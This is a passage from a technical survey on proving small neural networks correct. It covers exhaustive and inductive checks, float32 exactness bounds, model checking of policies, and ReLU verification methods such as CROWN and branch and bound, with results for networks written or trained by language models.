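where c is the number of times its digit occurs in its nine cells. The result is 1 if the digit is missing and 0 otherwise.

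If no digit is missing from nine filled cells, each of the nine digits occurs exactly once. A filled grid is therefore valid exactly when all 243 units are 0. This counting argument covers every grid, provided that the weights follow the pattern. The checker compared all 177,878 weights with the pattern in less than a second.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues verified the chess network, which detects whether the white king is in check, separately for each square the king can occupy. For each square, they gave the solver Z3 the network's integer weights and left the other pieces as unknowns. Z3 proved that no arrangement leads to a wrong answer. They had also run the network on 100,132 legal positions from random games and found no errors. By the 3/n rule, that test alone only puts an upper bound of about 0.003% on the error rate for such positions, and only 2.76% of the positions tested were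 checks.

### Following only the states that can occur

Some rules apply to a whole game. For example, the tic-tac-toe network, which scores the nine squares and plays the one with the highest score, must never lose. A checker can test this by starting from the empty board, letting the network choose its moves and trying every reply by the opponent. It does not need to check positions that the network's own moves prevent.

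In 33 of 694 positions, two or more squares share the highest score, so the move depends on how the surrounding program breaks ties. Bhattacharjee and colleagues followed every tied move, and the network lost none of the resulting 1,264 games.

The same approach works when chance is involved. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) describes each environment as a Markov decision process, which lists the states and, for each action available in a state, the probability of every possible next state. Once a network chooses the actions, chance is the only remaining source of uncertainty. COOL-MC starts at the first state, runs the network to get an action, adds the states that can follow and repeats until no new states appear. A second program, Storm, then calculates the probability that a requirement holds, within a small numerical error.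 Unlike a simulation, this calculation covers every possible course of events.

Gross had two language models write networks for three environments, the largest with 14,551 states. In all 18 runs, the first network written reached the best probability that any policy could achieve. For example, in a game on slippery ice, where even perfect play often ends in a hole, the first network reached the goal with probability 0.822.

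In the taxi environment, accuracy can be a poor predictor of whether a network meets a requirement. A taxi must complete two jobs on a 5 × 5 grid without running out of fuel. Accuracy is the share of states in which the network picks an optimal action. Two networks had an accuracy of only 39% but still completed both jobs with probability 1, because their errors were in states where a suboptimal action did no harm. Gross then added the requirement that the taxi never carry a passenger with fewer than 4 units of fuel. One network met it with probability 1 at an accuracy of 37.9%. After the language model corrected many of this network's actions, its accuracy rose to 98.4%, but its probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. A further round of corrections, based on the model checker's result, restored the probability to 1.

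Such a proof covers only what can happen in the stated environment. When Gross extended the task to three jobs, four of the six networks still succeeded with probability 1, and the other two always failed. Their errors were in states after the second job, which the two-job check did not cover.

The checker only runs the network, so the network's weights don't need to be simple. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) points out that the method therefore works for trained networks of any size. However, states and actions must be discrete, and the network must choose its action from the current state alone. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies the method to trained sepsis treatment policies, and notes that the part of the environment reachable under one policy can be much smaller than the whole.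 The resulting survival probabilities are exact for the patient model, but they are only as accurate for real patients as that model is.

A search may also find no error because it checks the wrong condition. *From Constraints to Causality* therefore includes a second search with its small binary network. The first search found that no input could lead to a wrong output, and the second confirmed that each input could lead to the correct one. If the model had stopped before producing any output, it would have passed the first search but failed the second.

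### Why a run in float32 can count as a proof

The checksum, Sudoku and chess networks were checked with exact whole numbers, but they run in float32, the common 32-bit number format. Float32 can store every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but not 16,777,217. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 in float32 therefore gives 16,777,216 again, and so does adding a second 1, but adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. Software libraries and processors add up the terms of a unit in different orders, so even a result from checking every input on one machine may not hold on another.

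Bhattacharjee and colleagues give a condition under which the order makes no difference. Every float32 number is a whole number times a power of two. In each layer, one can therefore choose a unit of measurement, such as one sixteenth, in which all the products and biases are whole numbers. For a hidden or output unit i with weights wᵢⱼ, inputs xⱼ and bias bᵢ, let

Mᵢ = Σⱼ |wᵢⱼ xⱼ| + |bᵢ|

measured in that way. If Mᵢ is at most 2²⁴ for every unit in every layer and for every input in the domain, the float32 network gives exactly the same results as the network in exact arithmetic. The theorem also assumes that the machine rounds to the nearest number and that no value is too large or too small for the format.

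Each product is a whole number no larger than Mᵢ in size, so float32 stores it exactly. Every partial sum is also a whole number, and its size cannot exceed Mᵢ, whatever the order of addition, because Mᵢ adds up the terms as if none cancelled. Every intermediate result is therefore exact. The ReLU causes no rounding, so the next layer receives exact inputs, and the same argument applies to each layer in turn. Under this condition, a float32 run on every input is a proof for any order of summation.

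The written networks meet the condition. The largest M is 1,279 for the arithmetic unit, 44,405 for the card-number checksum and about 1.3 million for the day-of-week network, all well below 16.8 million.

The theorem no longer applies if the machine uses a less precise number format. Many graphics processors can switch to one called TF32 to save time. Lehmann found that the switch changed the decisions of 11 of 60 written networks, so anyone who relies on such a proof also has to keep the number format fixed.

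Some weights do not fit the scheme. The Roman-numeral network uses weights such as 0.01, which has no exact binary form, and its stored value is a whole number times such a small power of two that M becomes huge. For these networks, Bhattacharjee and colleagues calculate how far rounding can move each result. Suppose the inputs h to a layer may already be off by up to e. The outputs of the layer, with weights W and biases b, are then off by at most

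e′ = |W| e + γ (|W| (|h| + e) + |b|)

The first term is the error from earlier layers, passed on through the weights. The second is the rounding error that this layer adds, where γ = nu/(1 − nu), u = 2⁻²⁴ and n is the number of terms that each unit adds. The calculation starts with e = 0 at the input and proceeds layer by layer. If the exact output differs from the decision threshold by more than the final bound, the float32 network makes the same decision in every order of summation.

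The last layer of the Roman-numeral network adds 33 terms, so γ is about two millionths. The total error is at most 0.0088 on any numeral. The program rounds the output to the nearest whole number, so an error below 0.5 does not change the result, and the bound is 57 times smaller than that.

The tax network shows how conservative the rounding bound can be. The tax schedule and the network both consist of straight pieces, so the gap between them is largest at a kink or at an end of the range. Checking those points covers every income from $0 to $2 million. In exact arithmetic, the network is within about $0.02 of the schedule. With the rounding bound, Bhattacharjee and colleagues could guarantee only that the error is at most $1.90. The largest error at any whole-dollar income was $0.18 when the sums were done in the order that the PyTorch library uses.

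### Thirty new specifications

The first 15 networks might have been favourable cases, and a language model could have met a standard task such as the Luhn check many times in its training data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore generated 30 new specifications at random, including checksums with arbitrary digit tables, routing tables, invented calendars with weeks of five to ten days, and invented tax schedules. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, received each specification in a fresh session and wrote a Python program that built the weights. It was not allowed to run the network, test it or search for better weights, and only its first answer counted.

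| Type | Specifications | Certified exact | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksums | 10 | 10 | dynamic programming over 10⁸ to 10¹⁴ strings |
| Routing tables | 10 | 10 | 2¹⁸ to 2²⁰ bit patterns |
| Calendars | 5 | 5 | about 292,000 dates each |
| Tax schedules | 5 | 0 | within $0.11 at every whole dollar, in one order of summation |

The five tax networks stayed within the $1 error limit set in advance in the scoring program, but none was exact to the cent. Only one is guaranteed to stay within $1 for every order of summation. The other 25 networks are exact on every input in their domains.

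That is strong evidence that the model can write networks for these four types of task, but much weaker evidence about other types, because the constructions repeat. For instance, all ten checksum networks use a row of spikes to recognise the valid totals. A smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B, passed 23 of the 30 under the same scoring rules, and 25 when it could think for longer and run its code to find errors. It failed mostly on the calendars.

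The checks took little time because these networks use small whole numbers or short binary fractions and reach few internal states. Simple numbers alone would not be enough, because checking a ReLU network remains hard in general even if every weight is −1, 0 or 1, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues note. It also helped that the writer had a plan the checker could follow, such as adding up one total.

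### When the weights determine the answer

*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* covers a much wider range of tasks. It introduces WEBench, a benchmark of 210 tasks in which a language model must build, change or analyse small networks. The model may not train anything and may run a network at most 50 times. GPT-6 Astra's results depend heavily on what determines the correct answer.

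| What determines the correct answer | Passed | Attempts scored |
|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | 448 | 448 |
| The weights and a stated statistical model | 256 | 271 |
| Behaviour on real data that Astra did not receive | 514 | 742 |

In one task of the first type, a network contains six counters that repeat with different periods, and Astra had to find the exact number of steps after which each output repeats. The answer can exceed 10¹³, but a permitted run showed only 1,024 steps. Astra read the periods from the weights and used the Chinese remainder theorem to combine them. It answered all 20 cases correctly without running the network.

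In a task of the last type, Astra had to change a classifier of pet photographs so that it treated pairs of similar breeds as one class. Astra averaged the weights of the two breeds, and all ten attempts failed. A photograph shows only one of the two breeds, so the average gives it a lower score than that breed's own weights, and another class can score higher. Taking the larger of the two weights at each position worked for eight of the ten networks. Astra could have found the problem with averaging from the weights alone, but checking whether the new classifier is good enough requires photographs.

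The gap partly reflects Astra's ability. Astra passed one of 15 photograph tasks chosen because it had done badly on them, while its successor, Astra 6.2, passed 14. But better models don't change what graders can establish. Graders can calculate the correct answer exactly from the weights for the first type, whereas even a perfect score on photographs is an estimate.

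## Finite checks that settle inputs of every length

There are infinitely many addition problems, so no program can run a network on all of them. A finite check can still prove the network right on every one if the network works in small steps that each depend on only a few symbols, because there are then only finitely many different steps, however long the problem is.

### One column of addition

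To add 478 and 356 by hand, we start with the ones column, where 8 + 6 = 14, so we write 4 and carry 1. In the tens column, 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, so we write 3 and carry 1. In the hundreds column, 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 834.

The result in the tens column depends only on the digits 7 and 5 and the carry, however long the numbers are. Each digit has ten possible values, and the carry is always 0 or 1 because a column can add up to at most 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. There are therefore 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible columns.

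If a network receives only these three symbols, returns the digit to write and the new carry, and is right in all 200 cases, then by induction it adds numbers of every length correctly. The first column has the right inputs because its digits come from the problem and its carry is 0. If the network is right on one column, the next column receives the right carry, so its inputs are also one of the 200 cases and the network is right on that column too.

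This proves that the network follows the schoolbook method, which needs a proof of its own. If column i has the digits aᵢ and bᵢ, the incoming carry cᵢ and the written digit sᵢ, then

aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ = sᵢ + 10cᵢ₊₁

Multiply this by 10ⁱ and add up all n columns. Every carry except the last cancels, which leaves

a + b = s + 10ⁿcₙ

where s is the number formed by the written digits. Putting the last carry in front of them therefore gives the sum.

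The induction fails if anything else passes from one column to the next. A network with its own memory could be right in all 200 cases at first and wrong later, when its memory has changed. Mohsenvand finds the same induction argument in Edward Moore's 1956 work on finite machines and in a 2017 proof by Cai, Shin and Song about networks that had learned recursive programs.

### Sketchpad's 2,446 cases

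Sketchpad applies this argument to a pretrained model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. An ordinary program, the runtime, draws the problem on a grid. At each step, it sends the model a picture of three cells and the name of the operation. For addition, the cells contain the carry and the two digits of one column. The model typically returns a digit, a carry and the next operation. The runtime writes the results on the grid, moves to the next three cells and starts a new prompt that contains nothing from earlier steps.

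For each operation, Mohsenvand listed every set of three cells that can occur, with the correct outputs. A digit cell can hold one of ten digits or be blank, so addition has 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 rows. Multiplication has 1,553, and subtraction and division together have 651.

Division is harder to fit into three cells because the next digit of the answer depends on the whole divisor. Sketchpad estimates the digit and then corrects it. In 4,100 ÷ 59, for example, it must find how many times 59 goes into 410. The model receives the digits 4, 1 and 5 and returns 8, the whole part of 41 ÷ 5. But 8 × 59 = 472 is more than 410, so the subtraction ends with a borrow left over. The model lowers the estimate to 7, which is still too high, and then to 6, which is right. Donald Knuth proved that such an estimate is never more than 2 too high if the divisor begins with a digit of at least 5. If the divisor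 begins with a smaller digit, Sketchpad first multiplies both numbers by a suitable factor.

Without further training, Qwen3.5-0.8B got 12 of the 2,446 rows right. Mohsenvand trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, directly on the rows. Testing a network on its own training examples normally proves little, but here the examples include every input a step can receive.

For each row, Mohsenvand also measured the margin, which is the correct output's score minus the highest score of any wrong output. If a row has several outputs, its margin is the smallest of theirs. A positive margin means the network gets the row right. Every 100 training steps, a program computed all the margins and put rows with margins below 2 back into the training data. Training stopped once every row had a margin of at least 3, which took about 20 minutes on one processor.

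### From the table to every calculation

Mohsenvand proves an equivalence. Let V be the set of views (sets of three cells with an operation) that occur in correct calculations. Write f(v) for the model's output on a view v and T(v) for the correct output. Then the model matches the correct calculation at every step of every problem if and only if

f(v) = T(v) for every v in V

The induction from the addition example proves the "if" half. For the "only if" half, assume that different outputs always leave the runtime in different states, and suppose the model is wrong on some view in V. That view occurs in at least one correct calculation, so the model's calculation goes wrong at that step or earlier. The finite check is therefore no stricter than necessary.

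The theorem treats the model's output on a view as fixed, but rounding makes the scores differ slightly from one device to another. If no score changes by more than τ, the correct score falls by at most τ and the highest wrong score rises by at most τ. The margin between them therefore shrinks by at most 2τ, so any margin above 2τ keeps the correct output on top.

Mohsenvand ran the check on the device that would run the model, a laptop with an Apple M4 chip, using 16-bit numbers in a web browser. All 2,446 rows passed in 3.5 minutes. The smallest margin was 3.02, for 5 + 6 with no carry, so the laptop result holds as long as every score changes by less than 1.51, half that margin. On a server with 32-bit numbers, the smallest margin was 3.96.

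In normal use, the laptop processes up to 32 views at once, which changes the rounding. When Mohsenvand placed every view in random batches, no score moved by more than 1.09, which is below the limit. But these were only a sample of the possible batches, so this part of the guarantee still depends on a test.

Larger changes in precision can break the guarantee. When Mohsenvand converted a model with an earlier adapter to 4-bit numbers, some margins fell from +9.4 to −8.9. On a new device, the software rechecks only the 10% of rows with the lowest margins, unless the user asks for the full check. A shift as large as the 4-bit one could make rows outside that 10% fail.

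### The comparison with language models

The 220 problems were 20 sums at each of five lengths, from 10 to 1,000 digits, and 20 products at each of six lengths, from 2 to 20 digits per number. The table shows how many answers were exactly right.

| System | Sums, 10 to 100 digits (60) | Sums, 300 digits (20) | Sums, 1,000 digits (20) | Products (120) | Total (220) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketchpad | 60 | 20 | 20 | 120 | 220 |
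| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 | 18 | 19 | 120 | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 | 19 | 17 | 120 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 | 18 | 9 | 120 | 207 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59 | 18 | 2 | 120 | 199 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B without adapter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 23 | 23 |

The best language models made mistakes only on the longest sums. Most of the errors by Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek-V4-Pro occurred because the models ran out of the 32,768 tokens allowed. The wrong answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the correct sum in 1 to 637 digits. Each model had one attempt per problem, so the difference between 216 and 217 means little.

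If the 220 correct answers were the only evidence, the error rate could still be as high as 1.4%, by the formula for clean tests. But the comparison does test the code around the model, which the proof assumes is correct.

### What the ordinary code does

The runtime arranges the digits, chooses which cells to send, copies digits during division and controls the outer loops of division and square roots. It doesn't compute any digits of the result. A mistake in the runtime could still produce a wrong answer from correct steps, for example by placing a row of digits one column too far to the left.

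Mohsenvand wrote the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proofs assume that correct calculations in the runtime present only views in the table, and that the pencil-and-paper procedures compute the right results. Mohsenvand argues for the first assumption from the layout of the grid, and the runtime also checks at every step that the view is in the table. The second is classical mathematics, like the equation for carries above. Neither is hard to believe, but no computer has checked a proof of either for these layouts.

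The guarantee also applies only once the right calculation is on the sheet. Mohsenvand trained a conversational version of the model that determines when to use the sheet, and it wrote the correct calculation for 92.8% of new word problems. In the other cases, Sketchpad can carry out the wrong calculation without error.

### Why chain of thought rules out a finite test

A language model using chain of thought writes out its steps, and each new step takes all the earlier text as input. At column 500 of a long sum, the input therefore includes the text for the previous 499 columns. Even if the digits and carry in column 500 are familiar, the input as a whole may be new.

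Mohsenvand proves that for any finite set of tests, there is a network of this kind that passes them all and fails on a longer problem. The proof uses a trivial task in which the network must keep repeating its current state, u or v. It starts with u, so the correct output is always u.

The network gives a score of R to the state it wrote last, which alone would make it right forever. It also has an attention head, a component that averages over the text so far, which adds

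4Rk / (S + n)

to the score of v. Here n is the number of tokens after the first one, k is how many of them mark a new step, and S is a constant stored in the weights. At first S is much larger than k, so the addition is tiny and u wins. Each step adds two tokens, one of them a marker, so the addition gradually approaches 2R. Once it exceeds R, the network writes v.

A larger S delays the error. If the longest test has 1,000 tokens, S = 3,005 lets the network pass every test and first fail at step 1,502. If a program instead gives the same network a fixed prompt with only the latest state and marker, n and k never grow, so the network is correct at every length.

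Like the narrow spike added to the exclusive-or network earlier, the attention head shows that tests alone cannot exclude such an error, not that real language models contain one. Mohsenvand also proves that if the earlier text can change each score by at most τ and every margin exceeds 2τ, a network that receives all of that text is still exact at every length. But this requires a bound on the effect of every possible text, which no finite list of tests can provide.

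### A written network that fails where predicted

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used induction for three of their written networks. One must return the length of the shortest path from a starting node to every other node in a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges. Each edge has a whole-number length from 1 to 5.

A node can have any number of neighbours, so at first there seems to be no finite list of cases. The network solves this by reducing all the neighbours to one number. It stores a closeness c for each node, which starts at 4,096 for the starting node and 0 for the others. In each round, it subtracts the length of each edge from the closeness of the neighbour at the other end, and takes the largest result, m. The node's new closeness is

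relu(c) + relu(m − c)

which equals the larger of c and m, because c is never negative. For example, a node joined to the start by an edge of length 3 gets a closeness of 4,093. Another node 2 further on gets 4,091 in the next round, and its distance is 4,096 − 4,091 = 5.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked the update for every whole number c from 0 to 4,096 and every m from −5 to 4,096, about 17 million pairs. Induction then covers graphs of every size. After t rounds, the closeness of a node is

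max(0, 4,096 − dₜ)

where dₜ is its shortest distance from the start along at most t edges. A shortest path never visits a node twice, so one round fewer than the number of nodes is enough. The network then returns the true distance or 4,096, whichever is smaller. It is therefore exact if and only if the distance is at most 4,096.

This predicts where the first errors occur. On a long path with edges of length 5, the 819th node from the start is at distance 4,095 and the 820th at 4,100, so the 820th should be the first one the network gets wrong. With edges of length 1, it should be the 4,097th. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recorded both predictions before running the network, and both were correct. The network had passed every earlier test on graphs of up to 200 nodes. No distance in such a graph can exceed 199 × 5 = 995, so more tests of that size could not have revealed the limit.

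The proof applies to float32, which computes all these sums exactly. In the 16-bit format float16, the network is wrong from the first edge of length 5, because float16 can store only even whole numbers between 2,048 and 4,096, and 4,096 − 5 = 4,091 is odd.

The network for mazes has an even smaller set of cases. A cell's next value depends on whether the cell is a wall or the goal, and on which of the cell and its four neighbours the network has already reached. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked all 80 combinations that can occur. This proves that the distances are correct on grids of every size, if the number of steps the network runs is at least the longest distance and at most about 1.4 million. Beyond that limit, float32 sums are no longer guaranteed to be exact.

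The third network marks which parts of a DNA sequence belong to a gene. It takes three letters at a time and can reach only three internal states. Checking what every group of three letters does in each state proves that the network is exact for sequences of every length.

### Training a network to use finite states

Trained networks usually pass long lists of real numbers from step to step, so there is no finite set of cases to check. One solution is to force the network to choose from a fixed set of states after each step. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, did this for six graph problems, including shortest paths and depth-first search. They trained on graphs of at most 16 nodes, using hints that gave the network the correct state of a known algorithm at every step.

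All the trained networks were perfect on test graphs of up to 1,600 nodes. On breadth-first search at that size, an ordinary graph network got 98.5% of nodes right, but it got every node right in 0.0% of graphs.

In Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's design, each node receives a message from exactly one neighbour per step. Its next state depends only on its current state and that message, and both come from finite sets. A tester can therefore list every combination and compare each result with the algorithm's.

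Edge lengths and other numbers can take infinitely many values, so the network stores them separately. It uses them only to choose between neighbours whose states have equal priority, and changes them only by simple operations such as adding 1 or passing a number along an edge. A second finite check confirms that the network picks the neighbour with the best number in such a tie. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova did these checks by hand on their trained networks and concluded that the networks follow the algorithms on graphs of every size.

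This guarantee covers the steps but not when to stop, because the number of steps came from the original algorithm. Training is also not guaranteed to find the right transitions. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova tried training without hints only on breadth-first search, and no network reached a perfect validation score. The best ones used their states to label each node's distance from the start, and failed at distances greater than they had labels for.

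An ordinary network may not follow the intended algorithm even when it is trained with hints. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026), Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained a standard network on insertion sort, which moves one item at a time into place. For 32 of 64 test lists of 16 numbers, the network's internal values contained the fully sorted order after four steps, though insertion sort needed at least 14 steps for all 64 lists. The network had learned a shortcut, so a proof about the steps of insertion sort would not apply to it.

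Mylonas and Spyropoulos then built a version with finite states. After training on lists of 16 numbers, it sorted every test list of 64 and 128 numbers correctly. This was shown only by testing, although the design is close to the one that Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked exhaustively. Without extra training signals about the state of the inner loop, the finite-state network failed even on lists of 16.

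### Proofs for networks trained only on answers

Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, trained networks using only yes-or-no answers and proved them correct on inputs of every length. The networks answer questions such as "is X an ancestor of Y?" from a list of statements about who is whose parent. A 7-billion-parameter language model, which training leaves unchanged, identifies which names match and who is the parent in each statement. A small block, trained on lists of at most 16 statements, then combines the statements.

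The block stores three bits for each pair of mentions of people. Once a bit turns on, it stays on. To update the bits for a pair (a, b), the block looks for a third mention k such that the pairs (a, k) and (k, b) both pass learned tests. It could learn, for instance, that if a is an ancestor of k and k is an ancestor of b, then a is an ancestor of b. The tests depend only on these bits and a finite set of input patterns, so the block amounts to a finite table, and two checks on this table cover all lists.

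The check for "yes" uses a chain of statements from X to Y. If the block has the right bits for both halves of a chain, it must produce the right bits for the whole chain in the next round. Each round can then double the length covered, so a chain of L statements needs about log₂ L rounds plus a constant, which is about ten rounds plus the constant for 1,000 statements. Other statements in the list can only turn on more bits, which cannot change a "yes" to a "no".

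The check for "no" sorts people into two groups, descendants of X and everyone else. Every list where X is not an ancestor of Y, so that Y is in the second group, corresponds to one small template with the same two groups. Any bit that turns on in the list also turns on in the template. So if the block outputs "no" on the template, it outputs "no" on every such list.

The checks proved that all 23 blocks that had learned their task were correct at every size. Mohsenvand also used Lean to check the proofs for nine of them. In tests with 1,000 statements, the blocks trained on the ancestor task answered every question correctly, while the language model alone answered 44% correctly.

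The proofs assume that nobody is their own ancestor and that each statement and question names two different people. They don't cover how the language model reads the statements. If the model reverses a parent and a child, the block can compute the correct answer for the wrong family tree.

### Proofs about a program extracted from a network

In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small networks to control a device that moves around an unlimited grid. At each step, the network receives the symbol in one cell, writes a symbol there and chooses where to move. The training data record what a correct program read and wrote and how it moved, but not its internal states.

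For binary addition, 25 recordings with numbers of at most three digits were enough to train a network. The trained networks worked up to the largest sizes tested, which were 5,000 digits for addition and 1,000 for multiplication. Another network, with 4,335 parameters, learned to simulate any Turing machine (a simple model of a general-purpose computer) whose description is on the grid. It learned from 75 recordings of five machines and also worked on five others.

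The networks satisfy only part of the bounded-view condition. Each step receives just one cell, but the network also passes a list of real numbers h to the next step. When it receives the symbol x, it computes the new list as

hₜ = A[x] hₜ₋₁

where A[x] is a table of learned weights for that symbol. Small deviations in h could grow over a long calculation. Papazov and colleagues therefore extracted a program with finitely many states from the weights of each network, and proved that these programs do exactly the same as the originals on inputs of every length. The proofs cover binary and decimal arithmetic and the simulation of Turing machines.

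Extending the result to the networks themselves requires assuming that h stays stable, which the experiments support but do not prove. It is therefore safer to run the extracted program.

### When training itself guarantees the rule

The proofs so far concern finished networks, but Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025), in *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*, proved that training will produce the right rule under certain conditions. They break an algorithm into templates, each of which gives the correct output for one small group of bits. Adding two 10-bit numbers takes 40 templates, although there are about a million (4¹⁰) possible pairs of numbers. The network learns only the templates, and a program applies it repeatedly to add the numbers.

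The proof concerns two-layer networks with infinitely many hidden units, for which an exact formula gives the average result of training. On a new input, the formula gives each template a positive weight w₁ if it matches part of the input and a zero or negative weight w₀ if it doesn't. An output bit that should be 1 is correct if fewer than −w₁/w₀ non-matching templates also set it. For addition, at most one non-matching template does so, and this limit is 4.

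A single trained network's output varies randomly around this average, so Back de Luca and colleagues average the outputs of many networks and round the result. With enough networks, every answer is right with high probability, and the number of networks required grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. The training examples must isolate each step of the algorithm, and numbers with more bits need new networks. Their result explains how a few examples can determine a whole algorithm, but it doesn't give one finite network that is exact at every length.

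Networks that process graphs can use the same weights for graphs of every size. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which training on finitely many small graphs limits the error on graphs of every size. The main condition is that neither the network nor the correct algorithm changes its output much between similar inputs. If every possible input is similar enough to some training example, the error is small on all inputs when it is small on the examples and training penalizes networks whose output changes too quickly.

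For any error ε above zero, a suitable finite training set exists if this kind of network can approximate the algorithm well enough. The theorem covers shortest paths, minimum spanning trees and other problems. It guarantees answers that are close to correct, whereas a check of finitely many states guarantees exact ones. The guarantee holds only if training reaches a low enough loss.

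## Proving a rule over continuous inputs

A continuous domain such as the unit square has too many inputs to run one by one, but a ReLU network divides it into finitely many regions. Each unit is either on and passes its total through unchanged, or off and returns zero. Within each region, no unit switches, so the network is a linear formula, and a computer can easily find its largest value there because the region has straight edges.

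### Searching for a counterexample

Earlier we asked whether f(x₁, x₂) = relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₁) stays at or below 1 on the unit square. To prove that it does, a verifier looks for a point where f exceeds 1. It writes the search as a list of conditions:

- 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 (the domain)
- a₁ = relu(x₁ − x₂) and a₂ = relu(x₂ − x₁) (the network)
- a₁ + a₂ > 1 (the opposite of the rule)

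If some numbers meet all the conditions, the values of x₁ and x₂ are a counterexample to the rule. If no numbers do, the conditions are unsatisfiable and the rule holds.

Two units with two settings each give four cases:

| First unit | Second unit | Region | f there | Can f exceed 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x₁ = x₂ | 0 | no |
| on | off | x₁ ≥ x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | no, since x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ 0 |
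| off | on | x₂ ≥ x₁ | x₂ − x₁ | no, since x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ ≥ 0 |
| off | off | x₁ = x₂ | 0 | no |

Every case leads to a contradiction, so in exact arithmetic the rule holds at every point of the square. For larger networks, a linear programming solver goes through the cases and finds either a contradiction or a point that meets all the conditions.

The same search finds the spike in g, the network that agreed with f at all four corners. One case in the search has x₁ between 0.3 and 0.4 and x₂ ≥ x₁, where g = x₂ + 19x₁ − 6. At x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 1, g is 2.6, which breaks the rule. A narrower spike would be no harder for the solver to find, because it can work out from the weights where the spike begins and ends.

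Proof is difficult because the number of cases doubles with every unit. A network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of settings, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Practical verifiers avoid checking most of them by first computing limits on what the network can output.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, gives each unit a lower and an upper limit. To find the upper limit of a weighted sum, it uses the upper limit of every input with a positive weight and the lower limit of every input with a negative weight. It swaps these choices to find the lower limit.

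On the unit square, x₁ − x₂ is at most 1 − 0 = 1 and at least 0 − 1 = −1, and the same is true of x₂ − x₁. After the ReLU, each unit lies between 0 and 1, so f lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that f is at most 1, because interval arithmetic bounds each unit separately. For f to reach 2, both units would have to be 1 at the same point, which is impossible because one unit's total before the ReLU is always minus the other's.

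The error can grow quickly with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin compared precise output limits for networks that read handwritten digits with limits that relied on intervals in some layers. The two differed by up to 5.6 for a four-layer network and by up to 792 for a six-layer network.

### Straight lines in place of ReLUs

CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps the connection between units by replacing each ReLU with straight lines. If a unit's total z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

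relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The right-hand side is the line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, at z = l and z = u. The graph bends upwards, so it never rises above this line. In the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so the line is (z + 1)/2. Putting it in for both units gives

f(x₁, x₂) ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, and the rule follows without any cases.

In a deeper network, CROWN works backwards from the output. It replaces the last ReLUs with lines, substitutes the formula for the layer before, and continues until the limit on the output is a linear function of the network's inputs. For a classifier, it computes a lower limit on how far the correct class's score exceeds each other class's score. If all these limits are positive, the network chooses the correct class for every input in the set.

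If a unit has a negative weight, an upper limit on the output requires a lower limit on the unit. Any line λz with λ between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU, so the verifier can choose λ. The choice can make a large difference. For example, the part of g that produced the spike, without the factor of 20, is

s(x₁) = relu(x₁ − 0.3) − 2 relu(x₁ − 0.4) + relu(x₁ − 0.5)

Its true maximum is 0.1. With x₁ anywhere from 0 to 1, the upper lines for the first and last terms are 0.7x₁ and 0.5x₁, so

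s(x₁) ≤ 1.2x₁ − 2λ(x₁ − 0.4)

With λ = 0 this gives a limit of 1.2, and with λ = 1 a limit of 0.8. The best choice is λ = 0.6, where x₁ cancels and the limit is 0.48. An extension named α-CROWN searches for a good slope λ for each unit, using the same kind of gradient method that trains networks. But no slope brings the limit for s below 0.48, which is nearly five times the true maximum.

### Branch and bound

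When the limits are too loose, the verifier can divide the domain and check each part separately. For f, splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ is enough. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the second unit is off, so f = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. By the same argument, f is at most 1 where x₁ < x₂.

Splitting also solves the problem with s. The verifier splits at x₁ = 0.4, where the middle unit switches on. To the left, only the first unit can be on, and its upper line is now 0.25x₁, which is at most 0.1. To the right, the first two units are on and the lines give (1 − x₁)/6, which is also at most 0.1. One split therefore reduces the limit from 0.48 to 0.1, the exact maximum.

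Branch and bound repeats these steps:

1. Compute limits on the output for one region. If they prove the rule there, discard the region.
2. Otherwise, look for a counterexample in the region, and stop if there is one.
3. Otherwise, split the region in two, either on the sign of one unit or by dividing the range of one input, and return to step 1 with each part.

The rule is proved once no regions are left. A verifier that splits on units always reaches an answer eventually, because a region where every unit's setting is fixed needs no approximation. In the worst case it must check every combination of settings, but tight limits usually let it discard large regions early.

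The verifier α,β-CROWN does this on graphics processors (GPUs). On the half of a split where a unit's total z is positive or zero, it can add βz to an upper limit for any β ≥ 0. The limit stays valid because this never lowers it on that half. A well-chosen β cancels some of the terms and lowers the limit computed over the whole box. This avoids solving a linear program for each region, so the GPU can handle thousands of regions at once. Another verifier, NeuralSAT, records each combination of unit settings that leads to a contradiction and skips every other region that contains it.

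### How hard the problem is

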